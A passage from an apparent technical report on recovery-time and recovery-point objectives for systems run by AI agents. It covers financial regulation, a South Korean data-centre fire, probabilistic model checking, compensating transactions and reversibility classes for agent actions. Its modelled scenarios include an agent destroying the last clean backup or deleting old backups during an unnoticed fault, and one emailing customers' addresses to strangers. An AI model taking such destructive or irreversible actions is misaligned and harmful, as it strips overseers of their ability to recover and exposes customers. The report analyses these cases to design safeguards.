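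According to Springlex's *Article 24 Components of the ICT business continuity policy*, a more detailed standard under the Act requires a firm's policy to specify that the firm "shall be able to recover" its critical or important functions within the RTO and RPO. The Act also requires firms to check their data after an incident and reconcile them with other parties' records. When firms restore backups using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. In *DORA038*, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, answers a firm that asked what "own systems" and "source ICT system" mean, and notes that neither term is defined.

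Article 11 of DORA covers testing. *DORA what CISOs must prove about recovery in 2026*, published by the recovery software vendor Elastio, says that all but the smallest firms must test how they handle cyberattacks and switch to backup facilities. It also says that managers can be personally liable for failures and that maximum penalties vary considerably between EU countries. This liability is a stronger incentive than the service credits in a cloud contract, but a firm can still make its target easier by choosing a longer RTO and defending it to the supervisor.

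British regulators start from the service that customers receive. Banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services, such as cash withdrawals, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable, and it must include a length of time. Since March 2025, these firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. For the firm, the service would be something like "customers get the parcels they ordered". The time the agent spent merging records would then count toward the tolerance, even though the database was answering every query.

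None of these rules includes a probability. Regulators describe the disruptions that a firm must be able to handle, which the British call "severe but plausible" and CPMI-IOSCO call "extreme but plausible". This approach could improve an AI bound. The firm could list the kinds of fault it must survive and require, for every scenario s on the list,

P(recovery time ≤ 4 hours | s) ≥ 0.99

The bound would no longer depend on how often each kind of fault occurs, which nobody knows for a new agent. Rare faults that need a slow rebuild by hand would have to meet the limit separately, rather than being pooled with hundreds of quick restores. This would require more testing, because each scenario would now need 299 flawless recoveries. The bound would also not cover any fault that the firm left off its list.

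### South Korea's data-centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which ran hundreds of South Korea's government computer systems. Workers were moving batteries in a fifth-floor server room. State auditors later found that the contractor's work had been subcontracted to two unlicensed firms, which did it without cutting power to the battery rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The data centre had turned down a fire-safety inspection five months before the fire because its server rooms were a security zone.

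The hazard was already known from 2022, when a data-centre fire caused a long outage at the messaging company Kakao and the government criticised private companies for poor management. Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Promised Within 3 Hours... But There Was No Backup* reported that the government then failed to build a basic disaster recovery system for itself.

| Date | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Share |
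|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 4 | 91 of 647 | 14.1% |
| 12 October | 16 | 260 of 709 | 36.7% |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 | 98.2% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% |

The total changed because the government didn't know how many systems it had lost. It didn't revise the number from 647 to 709 until two weeks after the fire, according to Sakshi Post's *36.7 per cent of online govt services restored after data centre fire*. By 12 October, staff had restored 30 of the 40 services in the most essential grade, so a quarter were still down after more than two weeks.

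Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* reported on 30 September that officials had also raised their estimate for a full recovery from two weeks to at least four. The recovery took more than thirteen weeks. Moon (2025), in *NIRS's Daejeon data center fully back online*, quoted an official who said that the work at Daejeon had finished six days ahead of schedule, but the government had drawn up that schedule after the fire.

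Much of the delay probably came from a lack of working computers. The fire destroyed 96 systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 had backups, but Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that none had server disaster recovery, meaning other machines ready to take over. Only 4.3% of servers at the site had it. At the end of September, officials planned to move all 96 systems to a branch in Daegu. Moon reported that by mid-November they had assigned only 16 systems to Daegu and restored the other 693 at Daejeon. A test that restored a file from backup would probably have succeeded the day before the fire, because the servers were still there to receive it.

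One system, the G-Drive, had no backup. It held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, and Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that it had 125,000 users. According to The Daily WTF's *A Government Data Center*, the Interior Ministry said the drive's structure did not allow external backups. In October, officials judged the files difficult to recover, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, and TechRadar described the loss as permanent. The ministry still announced in December that it had restored all 709 systems, because it counted restored services rather than recovered files.

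The 709 recovery times are also weaker evidence than they look. They all come from one fire in one building, with one group of people doing the repairs, so they amount to a sample of one for estimating how the government recovers from disasters.

The consequences mostly concerned the fire itself. Police referred 19 people, including the data centre's director, to prosecutors on suspicion of causing a fire through negligence at work, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's estimate of 59.7 billion. Their figure includes social costs, which are easy to leave out of a business impact analysis.

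In October 2026, the government set a new one-hour recovery target for 76 of its most important systems. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, it will run each of them at two data centres at once, starting with 13 core systems by the middle of 2027. This should help greatly if another building burns, but it would help much less if a faulty program corrupted the resident register, because both data centres would hold the corrupted version. The government also plans to copy the data of the remaining systems, and how well those copies protect against corruption will depend on whether officials keep old versions.

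### A recovery point for an AI agent

A recovery point for the order database is a moment to which staff can restore the data. The agent has several parts that change at different speeds, and each needs its own recovery point.

| Part of the agent | When it changes | Difficulty in restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produces | When the supplier releases or retrains a model | The firm usually can't copy them, and depends on the supplier to keep old versions available |
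| Prompts, tools and permissions | When staff edit them | Small, if staff keep every version |
| Memory, the notes the agent stores between tasks | With almost every task | The notes may disagree with the restored database |

CPMI-IOSCO recommends that a golden point, or clean copy, include identity, network and storage settings as well as data, because correct data in a wrongly configured system can soon become wrong again. As an equivalent, the firm would keep a dated record of the model version, prompts, permissions and memory with each copy of the database.

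The right recovery point may differ between the database and the agent's memory. Suppose that on Monday the agent stores a note that customers with the same surname and postcode are duplicates, and first acts on it on Thursday at 14:00. If staff restore both the database and the memory to Thursday at 13:45, they undo the bad merges but keep the note, so the agent can merge the same customers again. If they restore the memory to Sunday, they remove the note but also every record of the agent's work since then, so the agent might refund a customer it had already refunded on Tuesday.

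The staff could instead delete the one bad note, which is a fix-forward repair, or rebuild the memory from the restored database. Both require them to find the cause, and a note in plain English is much easier to find than a tendency in the weights. Good logs would help, and CPMI-IOSCO suggest that organisations using AI record each input, output, action and human override, along with the model version.

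Restoring an agent's files also doesn't restore its behaviour the way it does for ordinary software. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the agent will receive new orders after the restore, so the same weights, prompts and memory can lead to different actions. NIST's full-scale exercise ends with the system in a known state, but even if we know the state of every file, we can't fully predict what an agent will do next.

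Time is also a poor unit for an agent's RPO. A 30-minute RPO allows the loss of 30 changes if the agent makes one a minute, and 3,000 if it makes 100 a minute. A firm that gives its agent more work should either shorten the RPO or state it as a number of changes.

Setting separate recovery times for the database and the agent would be a practical way to address most of these problems. The firm could restore the database within 4 hours, have clerks process orders by hand, and keep the agent switched off until staff understand the fault. CPMI-IOSCO describe a similar sequence for readmitting an organisation that was the source of a cyber incident. The organisation must identify the cause, repair its systems and provide evidence that they are safe, then reconnect and run tests. The firm could ask the same of its agent's supplier. Keeping the agent switched off only works while the firm still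 employs enough clerks who know how to process orders.

### Recovery times in AI law

AI legislation has so far focused on reporting. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Neither law sets a deadline for the developer to restore anything to an acceptable state, so a developer could report promptly and leave the damage unrepaired for months.

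Financial rules can still impose recovery times on AI systems. A European bank that lets an agent run a critical function must be able to recover that function within its RTO, because DORA's requirement applies to the function, whatever software performs it. The firm with the order database is not a financial firm, so its 4-hour limit is not binding unless its managers write it into a contract.

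## Stating recovery as a property of a stochastic model

Financial regulators set recovery deadlines without probabilities, but dependability researchers have combined deadlines with probabilities since at least 2005. In *Model checking for survivability*, Cloth and Haverkort (2005) wrote recovery from a disaster as a logical formula that a program could check against a model of a system. The firm's requirement can be written as the same kind of formula, and checking it requires a model of the order database.

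### A model with four states

A continuous-time Markov chain describes a system as a set of states, with a rate for each possible move between them. If only one move is possible and its rate is r per hour, it happens within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−rt). If several moves are possible, the probability that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all their rates. The probabilities of future moves depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

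| From | To | Rate per hour | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Failed and unnoticed | 0.001 | The agent causes a serious fault |
| Failed and unnoticed | Restoring | 2 | Staff notice the fault |
| Failed and unnoticed | Lost | 0.04 | The agent destroys the last clean copy |
| Restoring | Working | 2 | Staff finish the restore |

Detection and restoration each take half an hour on average, which gives the usual one-hour mean. The lost state is absorbing because the system cannot leave it. Staff detect a fault before it causes permanent loss with probability 2/2.04, or about 98%, and the other 2% of faults end in permanent loss.

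Whether a failure is absorbing depends on what the model covers. *Formal Specification and Quantitative Analysis of a Constellation of Navigation Satellites* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes faults that engineers can repair within hours or days from failures that end a satellite's life. Failures of the second kind are absorbing for the satellite but not necessarily for the constellation. Unlike the firm, which has no spare set of orders, the constellation's operators can move an orbiting spare into place within a day or two, or launch a replacement in several months.

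### Formulas for availability and recovery

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) is a formal language for stating properties of these chains. Availability and recovery need two of its operators.

The operator S gives a long-run probability. The formula S≥0.999 [working] means that the database's long-run probability of working is at least 0.999. Replacing the bound with "=?" calculates the probability itself. An example published for PRISM, a program that checks such formulas, uses S=? ["premium"] to calculate the long-run probability that a system delivers premium service.

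The operator P gives the probability that the system's future follows a certain pattern. The formula P≥p [A U≤t B] means that, with probability at least p, B becomes true within t hours and A stays true until then. U stands for "until". If nothing has to stay true in the meantime, the formula shortens to P≥p [F≤t B], where F stands for "future".

*Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2017) gives a recovery formula while introducing the notation. The paper is about programmable chips in spacecraft, where radiation can flip bits in the memory that determines what a chip does.

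failure ⇒ P≥0.95 [¬fail U≤200 up]

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that once a failure has occurred, the probability is at least 0.95 that the system will be up again within 200 hours without any further failure. It illustrates the notation and isn't a result for a real satellite.

The labels "failure" and "fail" have to mean different things here. If both described the broken state, "not fail" would be false from the start, and no broken system could satisfy the formula. An auditor therefore has to check what each label means, as well as the deadline and the probability.

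Engineers can repair these chips by reloading the memory at regular intervals from a protected "golden" copy. This corrects even errors that nobody has detected. On missions with little power, the interval may be hours or days. The firm could likewise reload its agent's prompts and permissions every night, since they seldom change. It couldn't do this with the order database, because each reload would delete genuine orders.

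### Calculating the firm's probability

The firm's bound is

unnoticed ⇒ P≥0.99 [F≤4 working]

In this model, the probability has a short calculation.

1. Staff notice the fault before the agent destroys the last clean copy with probability 2/2.04 = 0.9804.
2. In those cases, the wait for detection has a rate of 2.04 an hour rather than 2, because faults that stay unnoticed for a long time are more likely to have ended in loss.
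3. The restore follows at 2 an hour. The two stages together take at most 4 hours with probability 1 − (2.04e^(−8) − 2e^(−8.16))/0.04 = 0.9972.
4. Multiplying 0.9804 by 0.9972 gives 0.978.

The database fails to meet the bound because it does not recover in time from 2.2% of faults. Nearly nine-tenths of these are permanent losses, and the rest are late recoveries. Even an instant restore would raise the probability of timely recovery only to 0.980, so a faster restore tool would be a waste of money. The firm could meet the bound by cutting the average detection time from 30 minutes to 14, or by cutting the rate of permanent loss to about a third of its present value.

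The formula is satisfied as soon as the database first returns to work, so the agent could start merging customers again a minute later. To require a lasting recovery, the firm can put one formula inside another:

unnoticed ⇒ P≥0.99 [F≤4 (working ∧ P≥0.97 [G≤24 working])]

The sign ∧ means "and", and G means that something stays true throughout the period. The formula requires the database to return, within 4 hours, to a state from which it has at least a 97% chance of running for another day. But the four-state model has only one working state, and the probability of running for another day from that state is 0.976, so any working database would pass the inner test. To represent an agent that will repeat its mistake, the engineers would have to add a separate state for "working, with the cause still present".

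### Starting from the disaster

Survivability is a system's ability to recover an agreed level of service, in good time, after a disaster. Calder and Sevegnani, in *Stochastic Model Checking for Predicting Component Failures and Service Availability*, write it as

no service ⇒ P≥q [F≤t ¬no service]

This is a recoverability bound, with "¬no service" as the acceptable state.

A model can include the random arrival of disasters or start just after one has happened. Avritzer, Carnevali and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability Evaluation of Gas, Water and Electricity Infrastructures*, call the second kind a GOOD model, for "given the occurrence of disaster". It doesn't need an estimate of how often disasters happen, which is usually very hard to obtain. The calculation of 0.978 was of this kind, since it started with an unnoticed fault and did not use the rate of 0.001 an hour. A GOOD model is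 useful for a new agent with no failure history but, as Cloth explains in *Model Checking Survivability*, it supports claims only about recovery, not about long-run behaviour.

The firm would still need to know which faults are possible, because the formula uses "failure implies" and so must hold separately in every failed state. The bound P(recovery time ≤ T | failure) can instead average over faults. Suppose 99.5% of the firm's faults are simple and recover on time with probability 0.998, while the other 0.5% recover on time only half the time. The average is above 0.995, so the firm meets the averaged bound, but it fails the formula because of the rarer faults. The formula is like the earlier proposal to require 0.99 for every scenario on a list.

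Calder and Sevegnani applied their formula to a critical communications service at a large organisation. The service has 35 sectors, and the sector they analysed relies on three radio sites with backup channels. The managers wanted to know whether a given fault needed fixing immediately or could wait until the next day. For a complete loss of service with every channel at all three sites under maintenance, the probability of recovery was below 0.8 within 10 hours and at least 0.9 within 40 hours. For every kind of complete loss they checked, the probability of recovery within 48 hours was at least 0.9. They assumed that repair crews would be as readily available after a complete loss of service as before it.

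These results come from curves showing the probability of recovery by each deadline. A system's curve shows every combination of deadline and probability that the system can meet. The firm's curve rises from 0.59 at one hour to 0.89 at two hours and 0.978 at four. It stays below 0.981 after that, so the firm could not meet its bound of 0.99 however long the deadline was.

A deadline alone can also miss harm that occurs during repairs. Avritzer and colleagues model a sewage works in Enschede, in the Netherlands, where a pump fails and repairs take two hours on average. Their formula requires the pump to be working again within 30 hours, without sewage overflowing into the streets first. If repair times are exponentially distributed, repairs would almost never take longer than 30 hours, so nearly all failures to satisfy the formula would come from overflows. The probability of satisfying it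 falls as inflow increases. When inflow exceeds what the works can treat, the probability is also lower if the pump fails later, because the sewers have had more time to fill.

The firm could add a similar condition by requiring ¬misdelivered U≤4 working. Even a quick restore would then count as a failure if a parcel had already left the warehouse for the wrong customer.

Formal definitions of recovery don't always suit this purpose. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (Zhang, 2026) calls a system resilient if it returns to normal after a fault and an outside observer can't tell that the fault happened. Hiding faults makes sense when they would reveal weaknesses to an attacker, but the firm's staff need to see the agent's faults.

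### Availability, repair times and recovery objectives as formulas

Apart from the recovery point objective, the measures in earlier sections translate directly into CSL.

| Measure | Formula | Result in the four-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over a week | P=? [G≤168 working], from the working state | 0.845 |
| Availability one year from now | P=? [F[8760,8760] working], from the working state | 0.84 |
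| Long-run availability | S=? [working] | 0 |
| Mean recovery time | R=? [F working], from the unnoticed state | Infinite |
| 99th percentile of recovery time at most 4 hours | unnoticed ⇒ P≥0.99 [F≤4 working] | False (0.978) |
| RTO of 4 hours, with the clock starting at detection | restoring ⇒ P≥0.99 [F≤4 working] | True (0.9997) |

An RTO does not specify a probability, so the last row uses the 0.99 from the firm's bound. The same database passes the RTO and fails the percentile because the RTO formula starts in the restoring state, when staff have already noticed the fault and the danger of permanent loss has passed. Writing the measures as formulas makes this difference visible because each formula specifies the state from which time is measured.

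The operator R adds up rewards, which are numbers attached to states or moves. Here the reward is one per hour, so the total is the recovery time. Rewards can also represent costs, such as repair bills. *Model checking for performability* (Baier, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) reviews how to combine rewards with CSL.

The model needs an addition to cover the recovery point objective (RPO), because none of its four states represents how much work the firm would lose. If the last clean copy is 15 minutes old when the fault begins, as it was for the merged records, staff must notice the fault within 15 minutes to meet the 30-minute RPO. The probability of that is only 0.39, so the firm would miss its RPO most of the time even though it nearly always recovers within 4 hours. Even if the firm had made a clean copy just as the fault began, the probability of meeting the RPO would be only 0.63.

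The age of the copy varies in practice, so the engineers would have to add it to the state, perhaps in five-minute steps. They could instead use a reward to calculate the average loss, which is about 44 minutes of work in recoverable faults when the copy is 15 minutes old. But the RPO is a limit, and an average has the same weakness here as it does for repair times.

Silva, Maciel and colleagues (2014), in *Survivability Evaluation of Disaster Tolerant Cloud Computing Systems*, use separate models for the two objectives. They write them as

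P(RTO met) = P(recovery time ≤ RTO)

P(RPO met) = P(backup time ≤ RPO − time between backups)

The RPO formula uses the worst case from the earlier backup arithmetic, with no detection delay. If the firm backs up every six hours and one backup in twenty takes longer than two hours, it would meet an 8-hour RPO in 95% of worst cases.

Silva and colleagues tried their models on a cloud service with a backup server in Ilmenau, Germany. After a disaster, the server sends five 4-gigabyte machine images to a working data centre. Detection takes 30 minutes on average and starting a machine takes five. They judged Vienna a good location for that data centre if the required probability of meeting a two-hour RTO was 93%. A data centre in Sydney would usually miss that target, because at the measured transfer rate of 0.57 megabytes a second, a single image takes about two hours to arrive.

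### When the agent chooses what happens next

The four-state model's fixed rates imply that the agent always behaves the same way. But what the agent does during an unnoticed fault can change its chance of being caught and the damage it does. Modellers represent such choices with a Markov decision process, in which the rates or probabilities depend on the action taken in each state. The invented figures below illustrate how much these choices can matter.

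| What the agent does while a fault is unnoticed | Detection rate per hour | Loss rate per hour | Probability of recovery within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 2 | 0.04 | 0.978 |
| Deletes old backups to free space | 2 | 0.4 | 0.832 |
| Asks a clerk to check a sample of its merges | 6 | 0.04 | 0.993 |

The database, the staff and the restore tool are the same in every row, but only the agent that asks for checks meets the bound. The recovery probability of an AI system therefore depends on both the agent's policy and the world model, which is why guaranteed-safe AI defines its specifications over the two together.

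If the engineers know the policy, they can put it into the model and calculate a single number. This is difficult for an agent built on a language model. Its next action can depend on everything in its instructions, notes and recent messages, so each different history could need its own state.

Engineers can instead calculate the lowest probability over all policies. Here that minimum is 0.832, which occurs when the agent always deletes backups. Calculating it requires a complete list of the actions the agent can take, but no knowledge of how the agent chooses among them. If the firm removes the agent's permission to delete backups, the minimum rises to 0.978. Adding a clerk's check doesn't raise the minimum if the agent can skip it. If the firm makes the check compulsory and also removes the permission to delete, the minimum rises to 0.993, and the firm meets its bound under every remaining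 policy.

### How well the model matches the world

This kind of checking, called probabilistic model checking, covers every state of a model and gives numerically exact answers, as Hoque and colleagues note, while simulation gives estimates from a sample of runs. But the answers are exact only for the states and rates included in the model.

Suppose the firm's engineers built their model without the slow manual rebuilds that 3% of restores need in the earlier example. Adding a fifth state for these rebuilds lowers the calculated probability of recovery within 4 hours from 0.978 to 0.954. A program could calculate either number to any number of decimal places, but the first calculation would not reveal the missing state.

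The rates also imply exponentially distributed times, which fit repair work poorly. Modellers can get closer to a realistic distribution by splitting one stage into several states, and Calder and Sevegnani note that a mixture of exponential stages can approximate any distribution as closely as required. This makes the model larger, and modellers still have to know which distribution to approximate.

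The systems whose models most need checking can be impossible to test. Calder and Sevegnani compared their model's long-run results with the organisation's safety case and past records, but they couldn't test its predictions about loss of service because causing one in the live system would have been catastrophic. The model treated faults in main and backup channels as independent, but the records contained evidence that they were connected, perhaps because a network failure can disable both. A model that misses such a connection will tend to underestimate the probability of a complete loss of service.

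Even if the list of states is right, the rates are estimates. Suppose the firm estimated its rate of permanent loss from 100 faults recorded over about eleven years of operation. The faults went unnoticed for a total of 50 hours, and two of them ended in permanent loss, so the estimated rate is 2/50 = 0.04 an hour. With only two losses, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.14 an hour. Across that interval, the probability of recovery within 4 hours falls from 0.995 to 0.93, so the firm can't tell from its records whether it meets its bound.

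Recent work tries to bring this kind of evidence into the check itself. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links several models of different types and estimates their unknown rates and probabilities from logs, live data and expert knowledge. The tool identifies how the models depend on each other, then analyses them in a suitable order.

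The motivating example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. The arm's success rate depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so engineers have to measure it in preliminary tests. That probability feeds into a model of the whole dressing session, in which the robot can dress the person quickly or slowly. The robot can't directly observe whether the person is comfortable and has to rely on an imperfect classifier.

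The order database has a similar hidden state, because "working" and "failed and unnoticed" look the same to the staff. A more realistic model would represent what the staff can observe and how often their checks are wrong. One model could describe the clerks' checks and another the restore, each with its own data. If the models were linked, the firm wouldn't have to put everything into a single chain, but people would still have to decide which states and connections to include.

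The model also doesn't reduce the amount of testing much. Even if the engineers knew every other rate exactly, they would need to see more than 400 faults without a permanent loss to show, with 95% confidence, that the loss rate was low enough. That is more than the 299 flawless recoveries in the direct test, because late recoveries use up almost a third of the permitted 1%.

The engineers could avoid estimating that rate by keeping the backups where the agent can't alter them. If they could prove that the agent couldn't reach the backups, and nothing else threatened them, they could remove the transition to the lost state from the model. The probability of recovery within 4 hours would then be 0.997.

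## Effects that restoring a system cannot undo

Even if the firm keeps its backups out of the agent's reach, a restore changes only the database. Suppose the firm's software emailed 40 order confirmations between 14:00 and 14:25, and six went to the wrong customers because of the merges. By 15:00 the orders match the payment records again, but those six customers still have someone else's name and address.

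Planners who rely on backups assume that a good earlier state exists, that staff can restore it, and that nobody outside has reacted to the bad state in the meantime. They test the first two assumptions when they rehearse a restore. The third matters little for most equipment repairs, because a radar that has stopped working produces nothing for anyone to act on, but it matters much more for a system that keeps sending messages while it is wrong.

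### Messages that have already left

Computer scientists met this problem in systems whose programs run on separate machines and exchange messages. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) describe the usual recovery method. Each program regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, and restarts from a checkpoint after a failure.

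Suppose the order program sends the stock program a message to reserve an item, then fails and restarts from a checkpoint made before it sent that message. The order program now has no record of sending it. The stock program then has to roll back too, and so may any program it has since contacted. In the worst case, known as the domino effect, every program returns to its starting point. Programs can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints.

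Restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. A printer can't unprint a page, and a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. So before a system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output. Researchers call this the output commit problem. A bank could handle a $100 withdrawal as follows.

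1. The bank's computer subtracts $100 from the customer's balance in its working memory.
2. It saves the new balance, or a log from which it can recalculate that balance, on storage that survives a crash.
3. It tells the machine to release the cash.

Suppose a customer withdraws $100 from a cash machine, and the computer saves the new balance before releasing the cash. If it crashes after paying, it restarts with the correct balance. If it crashes between saving and paying, the customer is charged but gets no cash, which the bank can correct later. If the computer instead released the cash first and crashed before saving, it would restart with the old balance and could let the customer withdraw the same $100 again. The system must also save each incoming message before acting on it, because the sender may not repeat it, and these precautions delay every output.

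The firm broke this rule when it restored the copy from 13:45. The restored database had no record of some of the orders the firm had confirmed at 14:10. A log of incoming orders and outgoing messages, kept where the restore doesn't overwrite it, would have prevented that.

But output commit preserves a system's record of what it sent, and the agent's problem was that it sent the wrong thing. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failed program stops, and exclude programs that keep running and produce false output. Saving its state before every email would not have stopped the agent from sending the six addresses to strangers.

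Language models also violate the assumption behind recovery from logs that a program given the same starting state and the same events will produce the same output. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that a restored agent words its requests slightly differently, so outside services can treat a retry as a new request. The agent may then pay a bill twice or restore a revoked permission. The remedy is to record every irreversible effect and consult the record during recovery instead of repeating the action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll an agent back.

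### Compensation in place of undo

A transaction is a group of database changes that must all take effect or none. A transaction that lasts for hours can block everyone else who needs the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which other users' work can run between. Each short transaction Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ that offsets it. The database system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or, if it fails after step j, the system runs

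T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The firm might take a payment, reserve the stock and then book a courier. If no courier is available, the system releases the stock and refunds the payment. The customer's account then shows a charge and a refund, whereas a true undo would leave no entry. Another shopper may have seen the item listed as out of stock and bought it elsewhere.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes how to compensate for a bad transaction while leaving later transactions in place. A conventional undo would also have to cancel every later transaction that had used the bad transaction's results, and those cancellations could spread. Compensation guarantees a consistent database, but not necessarily the one that would have existed if the bad transaction had never happened.

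Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the shop's supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to decide three questions of policy whose answers are not in the database: whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order to the supplier, and whether to keep the customer on the list.

Korth and colleagues also consider transactions that the system completed without error but that people later discover were mistaken for reasons outside the system, as with the merged records. To judge whether compensation has worked, they compare the result with a hypothetical run that contains the later transactions but not the bad one. Engineers can attempt this comparison for a database because they have the programs and can rerun them, but they can't do it for a customer who received no confirmation, assumed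 that her order had failed and bought the same thing from a competitor.

Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, but arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page on software architecture, also lists several ways compensation can fail in practice. A compensating step may fail repeatedly until a person has to take over. A payment that seemed to have timed out may go through after its refund. If the system sends an email or pays out money too early, no later step can retract it. The firm should therefore send emails and parcels only after every step that might fail, though this wouldn't have prevented the six misdirected confirmations, because no step failed.

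### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a backup also erases legitimate work that people have done since it was made. Brown and Patterson built an email system that could preserve this work (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). A program in front of the mail server recorded each incoming message and user request as an intention, such as "delete this message", without recording how the server carried it out.

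1. Rewind: the operator returns the whole system, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the problem.
2. Repair: the operator changes whatever caused the problem, for example a badly configured spam filter.
3. Replay: the undo system carries out the recorded deliveries and requests again on the repaired system.

With such a system, the firm could return to 13:45, correct the agent's instruction and replay the 40 minutes of genuine orders that customers placed afterwards, instead of losing them.

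Replay can, however, contradict what people have already seen, as when the corrected spam filter removes a message that a user read the day before. Brown and Patterson's system stored a digital fingerprint of what each user had viewed and compared it with the result of the replay. It ignored changes to content that nobody had viewed, since most of these were benefits of the repair. If a message that someone had viewed changed or disappeared, the system put a note of apology and explanation in that user's mailbox. If a user had deleted a message after reading it, and the replay changed its contents, the design called for cancelling the deletion and letting the user decide whether to delete the new version.

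The system treated undeliverable mail more cautiously. A sender who had received a final failure notice might have phoned the recipient or written to somebody else, so the system did not deliver her message during a replay. To leave time for repairs, it sent a provisional notice at once and typically held the final one for 4 hours. An operator who corrected the mail server within that time could deliver the message without contradicting anything the sender had been told.

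Brown and Patterson expected users to accept changes to their mailboxes if the system explained them, since people already accept notices from virus filters. That is plausible when the missing message is spam, but an explanation or apology does much less for a customer whose address has gone to a stranger.

The delay is more useful to the firm than the apology. In the earlier four-state model, the time staff take to notice a fault is exponentially distributed with a mean of half an hour. If the firm holds every email for h hours, the probability that the first bad one leaves before anyone notices is e^(−2h). To reduce this to 1%, the firm would have to hold emails for 2.3 hours. Customers could wait that long for a confirmation, but not for an answer in a live chat.

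### Five classes of reversibility

A firm that wants to delay or forbid irreversible actions first has to identify them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint dated November 2026) proposes five classes for the actions of AI agents. The last column of the table below applies them to the firm.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | Look up an order |
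| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state before anyone outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note after saving the old version |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an accepted equivalent | Ask, or use an approved budget | Reserve stock that the firm can release |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change a clerk's access rights |
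| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Email an address to a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the party responsible for recovery can already restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first of these conditions. If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. An action that the software doesn't recognise goes into R4 by default.

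Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 115 (57%, or 21.5% of all the tools) are in R4 and only 15% are in R1. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance and cover a particular collection of tools, so they don't measure how often working agents do irreversible things.

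The labels are also disputed. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. He rated 67 tools as less reversible than the draft did and six as more reversible. His sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but he put only two tools in that class.

This review can't show which labels are right, because the reviewer was a coauthor rather than an independent judge, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The direction of the disagreement is still informative because it partly reflects different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, and an action can look easy to undo if a rater doesn't consider those questions.

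### Perfect restores that erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. In some trials, a simulated colleague edited the file before the undo. Each result in the table held for all four versions of the test file.

| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
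|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited a different paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No restore, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No restore, colleague's work kept | No restore, colleague's work kept |

The restore erased the colleague's work, even though the restored file matched the original byte for byte. A test that only compared the file with its earlier version would have recorded a perfect recovery.

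The same thing happened with Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. The standard command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) removes the latest one, so when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

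In SQLite, it worked better to restore the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. The firm could separate merged customers this way without losing their new orders. Clerks would have to sort out any record that had changed since the merge, and their time would count towards the 4 hours.

How recoverable an action is can also depend on the software used. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A single recoverability label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

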